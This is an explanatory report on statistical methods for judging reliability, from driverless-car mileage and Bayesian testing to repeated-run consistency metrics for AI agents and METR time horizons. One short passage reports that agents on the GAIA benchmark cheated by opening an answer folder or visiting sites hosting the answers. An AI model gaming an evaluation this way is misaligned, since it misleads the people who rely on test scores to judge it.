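Driverless cars have the same problem at a more manageable scale. In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

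Showing an improvement takes much longer. The last column of the table assumes that the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers and that the fleet needs an 80% chance of showing it.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
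| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could easily miss the failure-free target. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. However, that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's fleet, because the published comparison covers only city streets.

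The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

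In the last row, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The any-injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The 3/n bound can check the results from single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning it had none. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without a serious crash put the upper limit at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles put it at 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes over the same distance, so the Atlanta result shows very little by itself.

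A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles found 85% fewer serious injuries than among human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies have to report even tiny scrapes, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

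These judgments are subjective, and the mileage figures came from Waymo because no national rule requires companies to publish them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limits. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Empty cars could make Waymo look safer in injury comparisons than it is, but they would affect crash counts less.

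Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in their study period. Fifty million miles without one would give an upper limit on the fatal crash rate of 6 per 100 million miles, over five times the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo has now driven enough miles to show fewer crashes, injuries and serious injuries on the streets where it operates, but not fewer deaths. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 40 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo's record also covers several years of software updates, so it is weaker evidence about the current version than the total mileage suggests.

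### Starting from a justified belief

Testing can be shorter if the assessor already has good reason to trust the system. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing starts, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000. Of the distributions that fit that belief, the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

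Suppose the requirement is a failure probability r of at most 1 in 10,000, and the assessor has confidence θ that the true value is no more than ε, or 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, a good system fails with probability exactly ε, and a bad one fails only slightly more often than r allows, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n demands without failure, the odds that the system meets the requirement are at least

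odds = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − r)]ⁿ

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1.

| Confidence before testing that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 3/n bound requires about 30,000 demands for the same target. An assessor who starts at 90% therefore saves almost three quarters of the tests, while one who starts at 50% saves none.

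In the bottom row, the assessor is confident enough at the start to need no tests, so any error in that initial belief becomes an error in the result. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight earlier successes would justify a starting confidence of 90%, but only if all eight systems had reached 1 in 100,000 and the new one were similar to them. A developer who trains a model in a new way would find it hard to argue that it is similar to earlier systems.

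The method also needs an extra assumption once a failure occurs. If the assessor allows for a failure rate of zero, the least favourable distribution gives every good system that rate. A single failure would then prove that the system was not one of the good ones, and the guaranteed confidence would drop to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to assume that any real system has a failure rate above some lower limit.

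### Weighting cells by the operational profile

Another way to save tests is to choose them more carefully. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have proposed dividing a classifier's possible inputs into small cells and estimating the failure probability in each one. The failure formula for single inputs then applies to cells, with wᵢ as cell i's share of the operational profile and pᵢ as its failure probability:

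P(failure) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

Take Pai's No Entry sign detector, with three broad cells and invented figures:

| Type of image | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign in daylight | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Sign at dusk or in rain | 9% | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| Faded or partly hidden sign | 1% | 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| **All images** | 100% | | **0.00154** |

Faded or hidden signs appear in 1% of the images but cause 65% of the failures. If the engineers drew 10,000 test images at random from ordinary use, only about 100 would show such signs. If they instead used 49% of their tests on clear signs, 35% on dusk and rain, and 16% on faded or hidden signs, about 2,200 tests would estimate the overall failure probability as precisely as 10,000 random ones. To find the best split, they would first need a rough estimate of the failure probability for each group, perhaps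 from a small pilot test.

The engineers can also use the same test results to calculate the failure probability for a different operational profile. At an airport where the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, it would be 0.011, about seven times as high.

The estimate depends on the weights being right. If faded and hidden signs made up 2% of images, with correspondingly fewer clear ones, the failure probability would be 65% higher than the table's total. The tests in each cell must also be representative of that cell. This is easier for small cells, in which all the inputs look alike and have the same correct answer, but a camera image has so many pixels that nobody could test every small cell. Broad cells such as "dusk or rain" are practical, but they may contain a few kinds of image on which the network nearly always fails.

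Small cells are not completely safe either. The National Academies explain that training data can never cover every possible input, so safety depends on the model behaving smoothly between the examples it has seen. Attackers have shown that it may not, by finding tiny changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer.

### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers often test a product harder than customers will use it, so that failures appear sooner. The simplest way to do this is to run more demands in less time. An online shop that receives 100 refund requests a day would take 300 days to collect 30,000, but it could put 30,000 test requests through its refund agent in a few hours. Each test counts as one demand, so the 3/n bound applies without conversion.

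Running tests faster helps most when real demands are rare. For the ten-hour mission with a one-in-a-billion failure probability, Butler and Finelli calculated an average of 1.3 years of testing before the first failure if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length save no time, and the average is 1.14 million years. They add that somebody must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking is likely to be the slower step for a refund agent too.

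Other accelerated tests make each demand harder. In the image-classifier experiment, Faddi and colleagues (2025) used two attack methods that calculate small, harmful changes to the pixels. Pan and colleagues report that reliability growth models tracked the misclassifications better when they included the size of the changes and the mix of attacks. Engineers can also inject errors into the system itself. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers put errors into the modules that a driverless car uses to detect objects and work out its own position.

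For electronics, engineers can convert the results of a stress test into a failure rate for normal use. The usual conversion for heat is the Arrhenius law, which gives the acceleration factor

AF = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy of the process causing the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent about 78,000 hours of use. The law works because heat speeds up a process that also happens at normal temperatures. The estimate would be wrong if the oven caused a new kind of damage, such as melted solder.

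No accepted law converts a learned model's failure rate under stress into its failure rate in normal use. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress is too high, and that "stress" may not even be definable for software. The pixel changes used to attack an image classifier have a measurable size, but that size doesn't determine how often the classifier fails on ordinary images. Two classifiers might both misread 20% of attacked images, while one misreads 1 in 100 ordinary images and the other 1 in 10,000. The attack may also expose weaknesses that ordinary images never trigger, so retraining on attacked images could cut the failure rate under attack without changing the rate in normal use.

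If the stress happens in real use, such as rain, engineers can measure how often it occurs and weight the results by that frequency, as they would with any other cell. Carefully calculated pixel changes almost never occur by accident, so their weight in ordinary use is close to zero. Attackers might use them often, but nobody can predict how often from a laboratory test. Pan and colleagues therefore want field observations to confirm results from constructed faults before anyone uses those results to estimate failure rates. Stress tests are still good for finding faults and checking that the system detects and recovers from them.

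### Demands that the tests leave out

All of these methods can fail if the test demands differ from the real ones. Suppose 10,000 failure-free tests cover only 99% of the kinds of demand that users make. The upper limit is 0.0003 for that 99%, but for the remaining 1% there is no evidence, and the system could fail every time. The upper limit for all demands is then

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0103

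That is 34 times the limit the operator would have reported. A million more tests of the same kind could not bring it below 1%.

Gaps of this size are easy to overlook. The National Academies warn that developers often simulate dangerous situations because real examples are hard to collect, and that a model can perform worse in real situations than in simulated ones. They also describe roads and hospitals as open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease will appear that earlier tests could not have included. Even a very long record in real use has gaps. Waymo's cities get little snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how its cars would drive in snow.

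## Repeated runs: consistency, robustness and predictability of agents

Suppose one agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while another always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have the same average success rate, so an evaluator has to repeat the tasks to tell them apart.

Evaluators use two measures for this. If pₜ is the probability of success on task t, and the runs are independent, then

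pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

The first is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second is the probability that all of them do.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Any other agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between these two extremes of 0.59 and 0.90. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as paying refunds.

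pass^k describes repeats of one task, so it differs from classical reliability over a series of demands. If five customers bring five requests drawn at random from the operational profile, both agents have a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of handling all five. The difference matters to a company that runs the same report every night. With the second agent, the report either always works or never does, and one trial run shows which.

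Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64, which is a biased estimate.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Results on individual tasks vary more than the total score, because gains and losses partly cancel. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that operate a scientific simulator, the total score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across reruns, while 59% of questions changed between right and wrong.

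### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who conducted the broadest study of repeated runs so far, surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Flight software must behave the same way every time (consistency). Aircraft sensors must work in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). Nuclear engineers model in advance how a reactor could fail (predictability), and aviation sets the strictest targets for the failures that would do the most harm (safety).

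Rabanser and colleagues turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. In the main ones, listed below, p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Trajectory consistency | 1 − average difference between two runs, in the mix of actions or in their order |
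| Resource consistency | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean), for cost, time and other resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |

The two kinds of trajectory consistency, in the mix of actions and in their order, can differ widely. For example, a refund agent might search, read and then pay in one run, but read, search and then pay in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order scores 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three steps.

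The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays outside it, since averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

### The experiment

In the final version of the study, the researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used its airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

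Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. One example was "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls".
- **Data format.** The tools returned the same information with different field names, date formats or layouts.
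- **Faults.** Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It does not yet include Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows four of the 15 agents.

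| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to wording | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The main finding is that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

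The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. They could open a folder containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted them. The final version closes these routes. Copying from an answer key would make an agent look consistent as well as accurate.

### A correction to the consistency metric

The study's preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the sample variance of a task's results over K runs by p̂(1 − p̂), the variance observed in those runs, and subtracted the ratio from 1. The sample variance has K − 1 in its denominator instead of K so that it estimates the variance of all possible runs.

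For a task with four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.20 and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.16. Their ratio is 1.25, which gives a consistency of −0.25, and the software rounded negative values up to 0. The ratio is K/(K − 1) for any mixed result, where K is the number of runs, so every task scored 0 unless all five runs agreed, in which case it scored 1. The metric therefore measured only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

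Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula compares the observed variance with 0.25, the largest variance that a pass-or-fail result can have:

1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that an agent completes in four of five runs now scores 0.36, and one it completes in three scores 0.04. The correction affects one of the study's main results. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's article about the preprint, reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87. New models and the GAIA fixes account for some of the change, but the old formula also made agents look less consistent than they were.

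The new formula has the opposite bias in small samples and overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time at random has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and its expected score is 0.20. For an agent with success probability p, the expected excess over K runs is 4p(1 − p)/K. The Princeton team defends the formula by arguing that it describes the runs that took place, not a hypothetical population of runs. That is reasonable as long as nobody compares a score from five runs with a score from twenty.

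### The same actions in a different order

Agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. In the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a weakness in planning. Resource use also varied, with scores between 0.68 and 0.81, which correspond to a typical standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean.

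Results differ on other tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tool-using tasks ten times each and found that agents repeated the sequence of tools fairly well, with an average score of 0.87. They were less consistent in the details they gave each tool, such as search terms and date formats (0.69). Order may vary less when a task has one obvious procedure. A different order is harmless in many tasks, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

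Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs.

### Rewording, reformatting and faults

Agents handled faults and new data formats well, but were less robust to new wording. In the tracker, robustness to wording ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when users phrased the same requests differently. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a misread request can lead to an entirely different web search, than on τ-bench, where it still leads to one of a few possible actions.

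Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than paraphrases. Part of the explanation may be that the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that reach the agent as faults is therefore

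0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%, not 20%. An agent that made 20 calls would have only a 35% chance of meeting any fault at all. Ten of the 15 agents have a fault score of 0.98 or higher, but this is weak evidence that they would cope with a payment service that fails for an hour.

The ratio can also be misleading. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets the same score of 0.90 as one that drops from 20% to 18%. Because the maximum is 1, chance can only lower the score of an agent that the change did not affect.

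### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The discrimination score is the AUROC, the probability that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

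Three invented agents, each of which succeeds on 70% of tasks, show why both properties matter:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 100% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator decide which answers to check. The second agent's confidence is slightly too low when it succeeds and too high when it fails, so its calibration is imperfect, but an operator could use that confidence to send a person exactly the cases that need checking.

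Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker has a discrimination score of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. On τ-bench, accepting only the highest-confidence answers gave better accuracy than accepting answers at random for just two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and the gain was modest.

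These results come from measuring confidence in one way, by asking the agent afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because companies that rent a model usually cannot see its internal probabilities. A separate program that checks the agent's work might be better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

### Violations and the separate safety score

Another reason to keep safety scores out of an average is that most agents score high. Thirteen of the 15 score 0.92 or more, so including safety would raise nearly every total and give users little information. The agent ranked second has a safety score of 0.97, but a shop would also want to know that it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and that the average severity of those violations was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is the worst.

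The severity scale is also lenient. The instructions to the language model that judges the logs describe a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. But the final metric counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns.

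### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only at the limit, where a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Two agents with 90% accuracy can differ in whether their failures are stable and whether users can anticipate them. The researchers think unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

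The reply holds for the two agents at the start of this section, but the published scores separate reliability from accuracy less cleanly than it implies. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.93 with predictability. One reason, shown in the third row of the confidence table, is that an agent that always states 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise its "reliability" by solving more tasks. Most of the tested agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench, so their predictability scores there partly measure their accuracy.

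The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy holds up better. The agent ranked last fails on 83% of tasks and the most accurate one on 20%, a fourfold reduction. The same two agents fall short of perfect overall reliability by 0.31 and 0.15, only a twofold reduction. Rabanser and colleagues concede that progress in reliability is not necessarily slow just because accuracy improves faster. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

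Studies with other measures also find that consistency can help predict correctness beyond what task difficulty explains. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared tasks on which an agent took nearly the same steps each time with tasks on which its steps varied widely. Agents were correct more often on the consistent tasks, possibly because those tasks were easier. Among easy tasks alone, accuracy was higher on the consistent ones by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.8 for GPT-5. The difference was about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got over 90% of both the consistent and the varied tasks right. Task difficulty therefore explains some of the link between consistency and correctness, but probably not all of it.

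In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to fourth place on very long ones, at 66.7%. This is a good reason to test agents on tasks as long as the ones they will do. It doesn't settle the dispute, because success on long tasks is also a form of accuracy.

### Credit for consistent failure

The outcome-consistency formula gives an agent that always fails a task the same score as one that always succeeds. This explains the last row of the tracker table, where the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-best consistency of the 15 agents, at 0.80.

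Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is useful even when an agent fails. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause, and operators can avoid giving it those tasks. If an airline's agent approves a refund for one customer and refuses it for another in the same position, the airline may also face complaints that a consistently strict agent would avoid.

The defence works only if somebody can identify the tasks the agent consistently fails. A company with a fixed list of routine jobs could test each one, but the operator of a chatbot that receives new questions every day could not. The least accurate agent's confidence would be little help, with a discrimination score of 0.57. pass^k avoids the problem because tasks the agent always fails add nothing to the score. An evaluator who reports both pass^k and consistency can show whether a consistent agent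 is also correct.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one. Rabanser and colleagues say users can reweight or drop metrics that don't fit their purpose. This can change how agents rank, since on consistency alone an agent with 27.6% accuracy would rank above one with 71.1%. The researchers fixed their list of metrics before running the experiments to avoid choosing ones that favoured their hypothesis.

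### Two benchmarks and one scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give different reliability profiles. They also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

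A reliability score therefore applies to a combination of model, scaffold and settings. A company that changes its scaffold should repeat the tests, just as it would after changing the model. It also needs several runs of each version, because a single run cannot show whether a difference comes from the new scaffold or from chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates the two by comparing variation between set-ups with variation between repeated runs of the same set-up.

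### Statistical tests of consistency

Differences between runs can come from chance or from a change in the task, and a statistical test can help separate the two. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, one using GPT-5-mini and the other Kimi-K2, on software repair, data processing and calls to software functions. They reworded the instructions or changed the environment, ran each version three times, and measured how often pairs of runs agreed on success or failure.

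Agreement stayed between 0.75 and 0.90 when only the wording changed, but some changes to the environment had much larger effects. When agents had to fetch a software bug's description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 25% and its agreement to 0.61. It still used nearly the same mix of actions (0.93) but in a different order (0.55). When the function-calling task required the XML data format instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1% because it wrote malformed XML, although the same function calls succeeded in JSON.

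The test for outcomes uses perfect consistency as its null hypothesis, under which any two runs always agree. One disagreement is enough to disprove that, so a significant result provides very little information. If all the runs agree, the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic requires division by zero. A test against a tolerable level of agreement, such as 95%, would be more useful to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent.

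The test for sequences of actions is better because it separates the effect of altering the task from the agent's ordinary variation. It checks whether runs of the original task differ from runs of the altered one by more than runs of the same version differ from each other. Raj and colleagues also propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, since an agent may reasonably explore at first but should have settled on a plan by the end.

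*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose status has changed. Suppose 12 tasks go from sometimes failing to always succeeding, and 4 do the reverse. If the versions were equally reliable, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This net gain of eight tasks is therefore only modest evidence of an improvement.

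### How many tasks and how many runs

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between adding tasks and repeating them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) models each task as having its own success probability, with each run as a separate random draw. If B is the variance of that probability between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task, the variance of the average score over T tasks with K runs each is

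B/T + W/(T × K)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for the two agents with 90% average success.

| Design | Same 90% chance on every task | Always solves the same 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Running 500 different tasks once each estimates the average at least as well as running 100 tasks five times each. But an evaluator needs repeated runs to estimate pass^k or consistency, and writing a good new task is often harder than rerunning an existing one.

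If an agent's true average is 80% and half of the variance lies between tasks, this formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for five runs of each of τ-bench's 26 tasks. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 5.5 points, because there are so few tasks. Five runs of each of GAIA's 165 tasks give a standard error of 2.4 points. Comparisons between agents are more precise, because all agents attempt the same tasks and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out, but small gaps on τ-bench still deserve little weight.

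Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators calculate the number of runs in advance from the size of the improvement they want to detect. They found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs of a whole benchmark, even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator would need about 4 runs of each system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 2 points would require about 9 runs of each system, and a difference of 1 point about 36. With a single run of each, the true difference would have to be about 6 points for the same chance of detection.

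Claims about individual tasks need far more repetition. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task could still fail up to 45% of the time, by the same 95% limit that applies to failure-free testing. Showing a failure rate below 10% would take 29 successes in a row. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) similarly finds that, in AI evaluations more generally, even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

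More tasks or runs cannot correct for testing with too few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of models would hold if the tasks, scaffold or benchmark changed, and separates the variation due to each. If model A beats model B by three points with one scaffold and loses by three with another, running a thousand more tasks with the first scaffold will only make the evaluator more certain of a result that does not hold with the second.

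## How the risk of failure builds up over a long task

If every step of a task has to succeed, the steps act like the parts of a series system. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

The multiplication assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. If the agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and it completes 61% of the tasks. The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. If half of the tasks carry no risk and the other half have steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average step still has a 99% chance of success, but the agent completes 57% of the tasks. Finally, the formula assumes that the risk per step stays constant. An agent that makes more mistakes as its log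 grows could complete far fewer than 37% of the tasks.

Real tasks seldom have a fixed number of steps, because agents choose their own route. Researchers therefore need another unit of length.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it focuses on length because agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

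Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran agents on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here S(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human t minutes, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which S(t) is 50%. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which S(t) is 80%.

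A time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By March 2026, the estimated 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, and explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned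 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it may seem. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. An agent's estimated 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails.

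The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double across model generations was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### A constant hazard and a half-life

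Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

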